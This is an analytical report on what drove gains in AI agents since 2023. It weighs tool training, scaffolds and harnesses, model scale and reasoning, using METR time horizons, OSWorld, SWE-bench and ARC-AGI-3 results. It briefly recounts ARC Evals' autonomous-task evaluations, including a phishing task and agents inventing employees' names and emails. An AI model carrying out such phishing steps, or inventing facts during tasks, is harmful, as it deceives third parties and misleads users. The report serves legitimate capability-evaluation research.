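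How much of this comes from training is less clear. *Qwen-CUA* describes its agent as built on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, but does not establish that Qwen3.7 has the same underlying model. The team took most of the comparison scores from official reports. Where it ran Qwen3.7 itself, it switched off the model's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. On at least one further test, Gym-Anything, which covers software from nearly 100 environments, Qwen-CUA had thinking mode on and Qwen3.7 did not. Qwen-CUA's lead there, 46.3 to 33.1, therefore combines the effects of training and reasoning.

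The Qwen team argues that its agent's results don't come simply from longer reasoning. On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen-CUA wrote about 3,600 tokens per task and scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did with six times as many. But this comparison with a rival model doesn't show how Qwen3.7 would have done with thinking switched on. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA wrote about 245,000 tokens per task, so reasoning could have mattered more there.

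Qwen3.7 must also have had considerable training in computer use already, since it completes 73.3% of OSWorld-Verified from screenshots, whereas GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the original test. The team began each round of fine-tuning for Qwen-CUA from a mid-training checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after pretraining had moved on to more specialised data. The comparison therefore measures what intensive specialised training adds to a model with some existing skill. A model with no computer-use training would presumably have started far lower and gained more.

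The effect of the last stage of reinforcement learning is easier to isolate, and it was small. On held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, the score rose from 0.734 before the stage to a peak of 0.770, then fell to 0.762 by the end. The peak gain of 3.6 points looks poor for a run of 1,000 updates, each with up to 2,048 attempts, that took about five days on 512 high-end processors.

But this was only the last of several rounds. In each round, the team looked for tasks the current agent still failed, collected new demonstrations of them from people and improved teacher models, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the resulting data. The starting score of 0.734 therefore already included much of the gain from earlier rounds. The team cautions against treating the progress between rounds as a controlled experiment, because the teachers, data and tasks all changed each time.

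Specialised training didn't improve results on every kind of task. MyPCBench divides its 184 tasks into nine kinds. On those that mainly involve finding information, Qwen3.7 got a perfect result on 86% of tasks, while Qwen-CUA, which had the specialised training, did so on 64%. Each kind has so few tasks that a handful of failures could produce that gap. On long tasks in the same test, Qwen-CUA did better, with perfect results on 63% compared with 49% for Qwen3.7.

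The team also added a command line to the screen tools, and both models did worse. Qwen3.7's share of perfect results on MyPCBench fell from 51.6% to 41.8%, and Qwen-CUA's fell from 58.7% to 55.1%, although both took about a quarter fewer turns. The command line is faster for many of these tasks, and both models knew how to use one. The Qwen team thinks they hadn't learned when to switch between it and the screen, which is consistent with how little GPT-4o gained from a browser.

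### Practice with tools or practice with the task

In all of these studies, the training taught more than how to use tools. When Golubev and colleagues' model learned from its successful attempts, it practised finding files and running tests, but also diagnosing bugs in Python code, a skill it would need with any interface. None of the comparisons above includes a control that separates the two kinds of practice. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same problems. One copy would practise with the command line, and the other would read the relevant files and write its fix in a single attempt. Testing both in the same scaffold would show how much the practice with tools had added to the practice with bugs.

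The starting points, by contrast, may make these comparisons understate what tool training adds. Every model except GPT-4's base version had already been through some post-training when its "before" score was measured, and that training may have included tool use. METR's comparison starts from a base model, but its gain combines the effect of tool training with that of the rest of OpenAI's post-training.

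The range of tasks is also narrow. The coding studies train models to repair some open-source projects and test them on repairing others, and Qwen-CUA's practice tasks are closer to its tests than to renting a server and installing a language model on it. None of these studies measured whether such training also improves performance on tasks like those ARC Evals wrote.

The evidence is strongest for tasks similar to those used in training. On these, good training has doubled or tripled the success rate of the same underlying model in the same scaffold, and has occasionally done better. This held for models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, with and without a stronger teacher, in code and on the desktop. The developers of the leading commercial models, whose results did most to overturn those of 2023, could run the same test by training one copy of a model with its tool-use data and one without.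 If they have, they have not published the results in a form that shows how much of the improvement came from that training.

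## How much does the interface matter when the model is not retrained?

Some agent failures in 2023 may have come from clumsy tools instead of weak models. If so, evaluators could have fixed them by rebuilding the scaffold, without retraining the model. Testing this requires a comparison that changes only the interface. ARC Evals' records of its failed runs suggest how much a better interface could have helped.

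### Sorting the failures of 2023

ARC Evals' agents failed outright in 36 of their 48 runs, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* gives a short reason for each failure. The counts below are this report's own interpretation of those reasons. A run counts as an interface failure if the problem began with the command format, the browser or the scaffold's markers. It counts as a failure of judgement if the agent had workable tools and used them badly.

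| Likely cause | Failed runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | 6 | Giving up after an invalid command; using the scaffold's own stop marker in a program; not scrolling far enough down a page; looping in the browser |
| Judgement | 20 | Inventing employees' names and email addresses; deciding that working phone credentials were invalid; planning to train a new model to count the dogs in one picture |
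| Unclear | 10 | Describing the steps of a phishing attack without taking them; opening the wrong BBC page; delegating a task badly to a second copy of the agent |

The clearest interface fault involves the stop marker, the text that ends an agent's command. When one agent had to write a new language-model agent, its code contained that same marker, and the scaffold presumably cut the command off there. Function calling should prevent this because the code arrives as the value of a named field.

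Other entries are debatable. The agent that didn't scroll far enough was looking for the result of Austria's 2022 election and decided to wait until the result was out, which also shows poor judgement. A better agent would also have corrected its invalid commands. The phishing run that researched the wrong person counts as unclear because the agent also got stuck in the browser. The interface would account for between 6 of the 36 (17%) and 16 (44%), depending on how many of the ten unclear runs were interface failures.

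Fixing those faults wouldn't have turned 6 or 16 failures into successes, since an agent that got past one obstacle could fail at the next. On the other hand, the human overseers had already repaired some interface faults during the tests. In the phishing run, the browsing tool listed page elements outside the visible window, and a person scrolled the page so the agent could type.

The GPT-4 agents got stuck in browser loops in at least four runs, and the Claude agent in none. Their browsing tools may explain the difference. The GPT-4 tool showed the model its past commands but only the current page. The Claude version also kept the text of every page visited, so the model could detect that a scroll command had changed nothing. The models differed too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

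ARC Evals' results also include a small comparison between two agents that used the same version of GPT-4. One had little more than a command line, while the other could also run Python directly, search Google, browse, summarise files and delegate work to copies of itself. The results table numbers the agents without naming them, but the details of the runs make it fairly clear which is which. The simple agent completed two tasks and the better-equipped one completed four. Both extra tasks were web look-ups, and ARC Evals had used one of them, the list of BBC articles, to improve its browser. The simple agent got further at installing GPT-J, a task on which the other delegated badly. With one run per task, these results suggest little more than that a browser helps with web look-ups.

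### Small faults and recovery

Interface faults compound over a long task just as formatting errors do. If each step works independently with probability $p$, an agent's chance of completing 50 steps is $p^{50}$:

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%, \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

Cutting the fault rate from 5% to 1% makes success nearly eight times as likely, with no change in the model's judgement.

Real agents can recover from errors, though. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its faults, its effective reliability per step is $1 - (1-p)(1-r)$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, this is 0.99, so the agent does as well with the worse interface as an agent that repairs no faults does with the better one. Tool training teaches recovery, which is a good reason to expect interfaces to matter less after it.

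The steps aren't independent either, which probably made the results worse in 2023. ARC Evals ran its models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next token every time, so an agent that got the same error message again was likely to try the same command again. ARC Evals suspected that these loops of repeated commands might be sensitive to the temperature, fine-tuning and the scaffold.

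Recent models recover much better. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through one scaffold on tasks such as handling email, scheduling and customer records. The scaffold rejected 3.3% of the models' tool calls as badly formed, enough to ruin most 50-call tasks for an agent that couldn't correct itself. But choosing the wrong tool explained only 2.5% of the 648 cases in which a model failed a general task on all three attempts.

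Ye and colleagues also injected faults into the tools. In the harshest condition, each call to a simulated service had a 60% chance of returning an error or a delay. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70.8% of the general tasks on all three attempts when the tools worked, and still passed 56.5% in this condition. The share it passed at least once fell only from about 81% to 77%. About 70% of the faults were errors, so an agent that never retried would have a $0.58^{10} \approx 0.4\%$ chance of completing a task that needed ten calls. But these faults were easier to notice than a missed click, because most came with an error code.

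### Better scaffolds for the same model

Interface changes had large effects on models with little training in the task. GPT-4o's OSWorld score more than doubled when it was given a separate grounding model, and also when it was given functions that acted on programs directly. METR's 8-point gain from a better GPT-4 scaffold was smaller and might have been due to chance.

In coding, SWE-agent, the scaffold that Golubev and colleagues used, was an early attempt to design the interface for the model. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a scaffold for small models, credits it with treating the interface as something to design in its own right. A result from Pimpale and colleagues, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), suggests how much such work could gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Elicitation covers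 more than the interface, so the interface may explain only part of that 29-point difference.

With newer models, a very simple scaffold does almost as well as an elaborate one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports software repair scores of 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 77.6% for OpenHands, a full framework. SWE-agent with extra tools scored 73.2%. The survey pools results from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the gap between SWE-agent and its minimal successor could come from the newer model. Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the scaffold. SWE-agent scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 points less than with Opus 4.

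Scaffolds for computer use still produced sizeable gains in 2025 and early 2026. *OS-SYMPHONY*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), has one model choose the actions while others help it. One keeps the important screenshots and watches for loops, one looks up tutorials in a separate browser, others find where to click, and another edits files with code. Yang and colleagues compared it with Agent S3, an earlier framework that also divides the work among several agents, on OSWorld-Verified:

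| Model | Step limit | Model alone | Agent S3 | OS-Symphony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 50 | 32.4% | 40.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 50 | 41.0% | Not given | 50.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | Not given | 47.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | Not given | 62.6% | 65.8% |

The framework added 14.5 points to the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL and 9.2 to the Thinking version. The choice between the two frameworks also mattered less for GPT-5 than for the smaller models. Both patterns fit the idea that a scaffold partly makes up for what a model can't do by itself.

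The interface accounts for only part of these gains. The framework also makes extra model calls, checks the agent's work and gives it access to tutorials. Many of the comparison scores come from the official leaderboard, where teams ran their own systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.8% without any framework, about the same as GPT-5 inside Agent S3. Screen-only agents have since passed 85%.

### Claude Code and Codex against plain scaffolds

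Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. If a polished scaffold brings out much more of a model's ability, evaluators who use plain ones will underestimate the model. METR checked this in February 2026 by measuring time horizons with both kinds of scaffold.

METR's simplest scaffold is a plain ReAct loop. Its other scaffold, Triframe, prompts for advice, generates several possible actions, has the model rate them and carries out the best one. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5, then resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code led ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex led Triframe in 14.5%. METR found neither difference statistically significant, and earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models had shown no major improvement either.

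METR looked for problems that might have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. It rescored runs in which the grader had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. Some problems remained. With Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering more help even though there was no user, presumably because people normally use Codex interactively. METR also tested the general GPT-5 model rather than the version OpenAI had specialised for Codex.

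The result doesn't show that every interface is adequate, because ReAct, though plain, gives the model working tools and lets it see their output. Time horizons also have wide margins of error, so METR's test could have missed a modest advantage.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) did find a difference between scaffolds with the same Claude model. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair test, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. The two findings can both be right if METR's plain scaffolds are better than the standardised one, or if Claude Code's features help more with repairing large projects than with METR's mixture of tasks.

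### Studies that vary the harness

Starace made a more controlled comparison on GAIA and registered his predictions in advance. He ran five recent models, with reasoning modes off, in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop; one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that wrote a complete plan before acting.

The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. If those count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap at this level was 6 points.

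Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this was true on the easier questions, with the affected attempts left out:

| Claude model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

Opus had the largest gap of the three on the harder questions. A strong model may still perform well with an awkward scaffold as long as the task is well within its ability.

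But ReAct also had different tools. It operated a browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both of those scaffolds improved Opus's results over ReAct by nearly the same amount, so their shared tools are at least as likely an explanation as the way they organised the work. The number of tool calls also fits this explanation. On the harder questions, the ReAct agents averaged 22 calls, compared with about 9 and 6 for the other two, and operating a browser takes a call for almost every click.

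Larger comparisons also find that the effect depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found the same. It also reran the same model in the same harness, because a difference between two harnesses could otherwise just be normal variation between runs. Some pairs of model and harness did show an effect, but a harness that helped one model could hurt another.

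The same paper cites a benchmark in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This suggests that the model matters more, though the comparison is slightly unfair because twelve results will usually spread further than five. The paper also cites a case in which a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A bad connection can lower a score by more than the difference between most models. An evaluator who saw only the 19.1% might well conclude that the model was weak.

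*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested directly whether better models depend less on their harness. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and measured how much each model's results varied between harnesses. On a measure with a threshold of 0.8, presumably the share of tasks that earned at least 80% of the credit, models with higher average scores varied less (a correlation of −0.73). For full credit, the correlation was +0.16, close to no relationship. Both figures are rough because there were only ten models. A better model might reliably complete most of a task in any harness but still depend on the particular harness for the last details.

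Researchers also disagree about whether changing the harness changes how models rank. *Mingbird* cites a study of 66 configurations in which the rankings reversed between harnesses. Starace cites a study with 33 scaffolds in which the absolute scores shifted but the rankings stayed stable.

### The ARC-AGI-3 gap

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize maintains, is a set of simple turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it isn't the share of games solved.

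In the Standard harness, the model sees the game and whatever notes it has chosen to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the record when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before answering. At matching levels, the results were:

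| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, but scores stayed below those with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level.

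OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

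OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The settings also weren't tailored to the puzzles. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of a developer's service. ARC Prize now reports results with such settings alongside results from its Standard harness. It keeps the Standard harness to give models from different companies the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way.

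OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and with long conversations summarised. The official harness therefore ran the model under conditions it hadn't been trained for. Training may have made this part of the interface more important, because the model had learned to rely on a memory that the harness removed.

A simpler explanation is that any player does worse if it keeps forgetting what it was thinking. Either way, retained reasoning can't be the whole cause. With reasoning effort set to none, there should have been little reasoning to preserve, but the gap was still 61.5 points, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have contributed.

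### Does tool training make the interface less important?

Training models to use tools has probably made a polished interface less important. A trained model can correct a rejected call, work from a bare command line and work around a service that keeps failing. This would explain why METR's plain scaffolds matched Claude Code and Codex, and why a minimal coding scaffold came within a point of a full framework. The same training would have helped with several of the 2023 interface failures, such as the agent that gave up after one invalid command.

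A model can't make up for something the interface leaves out by recovering from its errors. If a scaffold discards the model's earlier reasoning, lacks a needed tool or is badly connected to the test, even a very capable model can lose tens of points. These faults are also harder to detect than invalid commands, which are visible in the record of a run. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning just appears confused, as GPT-5.6 Sol did until OpenAI examined its attempts.

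A direct test would use two copies of one model, one from before tool training and one from after, and run both in a poor interface and a good one. If $S$ is the score, the hypothesis predicts that

$$S_{\text{after, good}} - S_{\text{after, poor}} < S_{\text{before, good}} - S_{\text{before, poor}}.$$

The harness studies of 2026 use models that developers had already trained on tools, so they can only show how the harness affects models with that training. They also tend to change several parts of the harness at once. To isolate the effect of the command format, an evaluator could test a current model twice with the same tools, instructions, memory and limits, using the marked text commands of 2023 in the first test and native function calls in the second.

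## How much is owed to larger models and better reasoning?

After 2023, developers trained models to use tools, but they also pretrained larger models, taught models to reason at length before acting, and lengthened context windows. Evaluators let agents use far more text per task. Any of these other changes could have made a failing agent succeed without any practice in a browser or a terminal.

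### How better models could fix the failures of 2023

A model that has learned more from pretraining is more likely to recognise an error message and know the usual fix. It may also make up fewer facts, such as the employees' names and email addresses that ARC Evals' agents invented. On a loosely related test, a set of questions about people, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 52% and GPT-4.5 had a rate of 19% (OpenAI, 2025, GPT-4.5 system card). GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the company presents it mainly as a step up in pretraining.

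Reasoning could help with loops. A model that thinks before acting can notice that it is about to repeat a failed command and consider other explanations for the error. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, sorted failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024:

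| Why the run failed | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Loops almost disappeared with o1. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the table's other rows don't show that it reasons worse. But better reasoning isn't the only thing that reduces loops. Kwa and colleagues saw models begin to recover better from mistakes with GPT-4o, which came out before OpenAI's reasoning models.

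Some errors have nothing to do with tools. One task required finding the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o misread the task and wrote code that considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, correctly included older ones. Practice with a command line might not have fixed GPT-4o's error.

A longer context window helps the agent remember what it has tried. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record. A window of 8,000 tokens is full after 16 steps, and the scaffold must then drop part of the record. If it drops a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it.

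A larger token budget gives an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. METR allowed 2 million tokens per attempt for DeepSeek-V3, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 coding model. But it found only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after 5 million tokens, and it had raised that model's budget partly because a limitation of OpenAI's service made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. The larger budgets alone therefore probably explain little of the improvement.

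### A trend that began before tool training

METR's time-horizon series is the best long-run evidence for the effect of better models. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability. When $t = h$, $p = \sigma(0) = 50\%$, so $h$ is the time horizon.

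A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The values below come from METR's original task set.

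| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Under 1 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 4 to 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 82 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46 to 169 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

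The estimates given earlier, about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, come from METR's newer, larger task set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

The case for larger models is strongest in the early part of this series. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon grew about 135-fold in 49 months, or one doubling every seven months, all before OpenAI released function calling. Extending that trend to April 2025 gives a horizon of about 65 minutes, well inside o3's interval. Kwa and colleagues also estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six to ten months. On this reading, the successes of 2025 were to be expected from continued growth in training, whether or not developers taught models to use tools.

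The line fits less well after that, reaching only about three hours by February 2026, a quarter of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning to make models better agents could explain the faster growth since 2024, though they say this might be a one-time boost.

The early part of the line also measures something different. GPT-2's horizon comes from tasks of under a minute, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. METR assumed the model would fail all the longer tasks because its context window was too short for the scaffold. GPT-4's horizon already includes the benefit of post-training, which METR had found to be large when it compared GPT-4 with its base model. The causes of the steady trend may therefore have changed over time.

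METR's tasks may also be well suited to agent training. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program can score every METR task, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from an online forum, adds that developers are trying to improve performance on the kinds of task METR uses.

### Holding the scaffold steady

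METR used a basic scaffold called Modular, which offers Python and a command line, for most models up to late 2024. With this scaffold, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29 minutes. A better scaffold can't explain this rise. But the two models differ in pretraining, post-training and context length, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

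METR changed the scaffold for o1 and o1-preview because, according to Kwa and colleagues, these models seemed to struggle with tool use, with feedback from their surroundings, and with acting as agents in general. The American and British AI safety institutes reported similar problems with the tool calls and output format of an early version of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In its first tests of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, METR found that neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, though it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on their abilities.

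These early troubles are evidence that better reasoning doesn't fully explain the improvement in agents. A model could be unusually good at mathematics and science and still be a mediocre agent until somebody adapted the scaffold to it. OpenAI then trained o3 to use tools, and o3's horizon was more than twice o1's. But OpenAI made too many other changes at the same time for the comparison to show which mattered most.

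Scaffolds can still make a large difference to individual results. METR's preliminary time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The task sets weren't identical, but the gap is larger than the one between o1 and o3.

### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

GPT-4.5, from February 2025, comes closest to a test of scale alone. OpenAI expanded the model's pretraining but didn't train it to reason at length. Its post-training combined some new techniques with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o.

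METR had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and estimated its time horizon at around 30 minutes, about three times GPT-4o's 9 minutes and not far below o1's 39. If its post-training really was similar to GPT-4o's, pretraining alone may have improved the time horizon nearly as much as teaching o1 to reason did.

However, METR ran GPT-4.5 in a scaffold optimised for o1 and GPT-4o in a different one, Modular, so the scaffold may have contributed to the difference between them. The gain was smaller in OpenAI's own coding test, where GPT-4.5 solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified, 2 to 7 points more than GPT-4o.

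The two results are easier to reconcile if horizons in this range are easy to lengthen. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder beyond that. Lengthening a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost all of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o falls in the easy range, unlike o3's gain over o1.

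OpenAI also compared GPT-4.5 with deep research, its o3-based browsing agent:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | About 68% |
| Tasks related to replication | 40% | 78% |
| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 20% | About 46% |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 11% | 11% |

The second row is the most relevant to the 2023 tests because its tasks include setting up the open-source model Mistral 7B, much like ARC Evals' GPT-J task. The model being tested wrote Python commands as text, and a simple program extracted and ran them. GPT-4.5's score of 40% suggests that a larger model without reasoning training can do a good share of such work through this older kind of interface.

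But an earlier version of GPT-4.5, tested before OpenAI added its safety measures, scored only 25%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which may come from further post-training. Deep research scored almost twice as high as the final version, but it had both reasoning training and practice with tools, so these results can't show how much each contributed to its lead.

Reasoning models didn't always outperform larger models. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on the freelance coding jobs, and o1 also scored 11% on the machine-learning competitions.

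### Turning reasoning on and off

Comparing two versions of the same model gives a better measure of how much reasoning contributes. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. R1 is generally understood to come from V3's base model, though METR's report doesn't discuss this. METR used the same scaffold for both, with small adjustments for each model.

| DeepSeek models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
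|---|---|---|
| First versions | 18 minutes (V3) | 27 minutes (R1) |
| Updated versions | 23 minutes (V3-0324) | 31 minutes (R1-0528) |

Reasoning lengthened the time horizon by 46% in the first pair and 35% in the second. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, but errors in METR's measurements tend to affect all models alike, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests.

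The reasoning models also had four times the token budget, though METR didn't expect a larger budget to help the other models much. They ran at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0, which may have given R1 a small advantage by making it less likely to get stuck in loops.

Two results from the previous section allow similar comparisons. Without any framework, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B beat the Instruct version by 8.6 points on OSWorld-Verified. On ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 27.5 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 2 points with OpenAI's adapter, where there was little room to improve.

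Reasoning helped in each case, though usually much less than the changes since 2023 did. But switching reasoning off doesn't undo what a model learned while training to reason. Astra without visible reasoning may still choose better actions than a model that never had that training, so these comparisons probably understate what reasoning training contributed.

### Did computer use catch up with coding?

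METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on several tests. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding and reasoning, and about two years behind, but they were doubling at similar rates. If training on screens had caused most of the progress in computer use, horizons there should have started to grow faster than those in coding once the training began.

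Inaccurate mouse clicks might have held computer use back. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. But METR noted that inaccurate clicks might not explain the low time horizon on WebArena, where agents can read each page as structured text.

The similar growth rates seem to favour a general cause such as larger models or better reasoning. But developers were training coding agents at the same time, so coding and computer use could each have improved through separate training. There is also hardly any earlier period to compare with, because OSWorld appeared in April 2024, six months before Anthropic released its first computer-use model.

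METR's method allows a rough update. For tests that publish only an overall score, METR assumes $\beta \approx 0.6$, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the Claude models' score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 41.4% to 86.0%, with the same interface and step limit. Their odds of success rose from about 0.71 to 6.1. If all the tasks were equally long, the number of doublings would be

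$$\frac{\ln(6.14/0.71)}{0.6} \approx 3.6.$$

That is one doubling about every three and a half months. METR's figure for software since 2024 is about four months, so computer-use ability may have grown slightly faster. The difference is too small to trust because METR's $\beta$ is an average from software tasks and the lengths of OSWorld tasks vary.

The same method gives a rough horizon for computer use. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* puts the median human time on an OSWorld task at about 112 seconds. A score of 86% on tasks of that length implies a horizon of about 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 implies about 20 minutes, which is similar even though the two tests are very different. Intensive training on screens has greatly improved the scores, but both horizons are still tens of times shorter than the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus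 4.6 on software.

### Why there may be no single answer

Suppose a test gives these results for an old and a new model, each with and without tool training. The numbers are invented.

| | Without tool training | With tool training |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 30% |
| New model | 10% | 70% |

The new trained model scores 65 points higher than the old untrained one. Training the old model first adds 25 points, and switching to the new model then adds 40. Switching models first adds only 5 points, and training then adds 60. Tool training can therefore correctly be credited with either 25 or 60 points, depending on the order.

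The difference between them is the interaction, the part of the gain that requires both changes:

$$70 - 30 - 10 + 5 = 35 \text{ points}.$$

Averaging the two orders would attribute 42.5 points to training and 22.5 to the new model. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the 35-point interaction, but it doesn't show which cause produced those points.

The answer also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or ratios, so two researchers with the same data could reach different conclusions. In this example, training multiplies the success rate by 6 for the old model and 7 for the new one, while switching to the new model multiplies it by 2 or 2.3. With ratios, the order hardly matters, and training accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

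The benefits of a stronger model and of training in tool or computer use probably depend on each other. An agent has to choose the right button and also click it accurately, so improving one skill helps little if the other is poor. A stronger model also succeeds more often during practice, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce.

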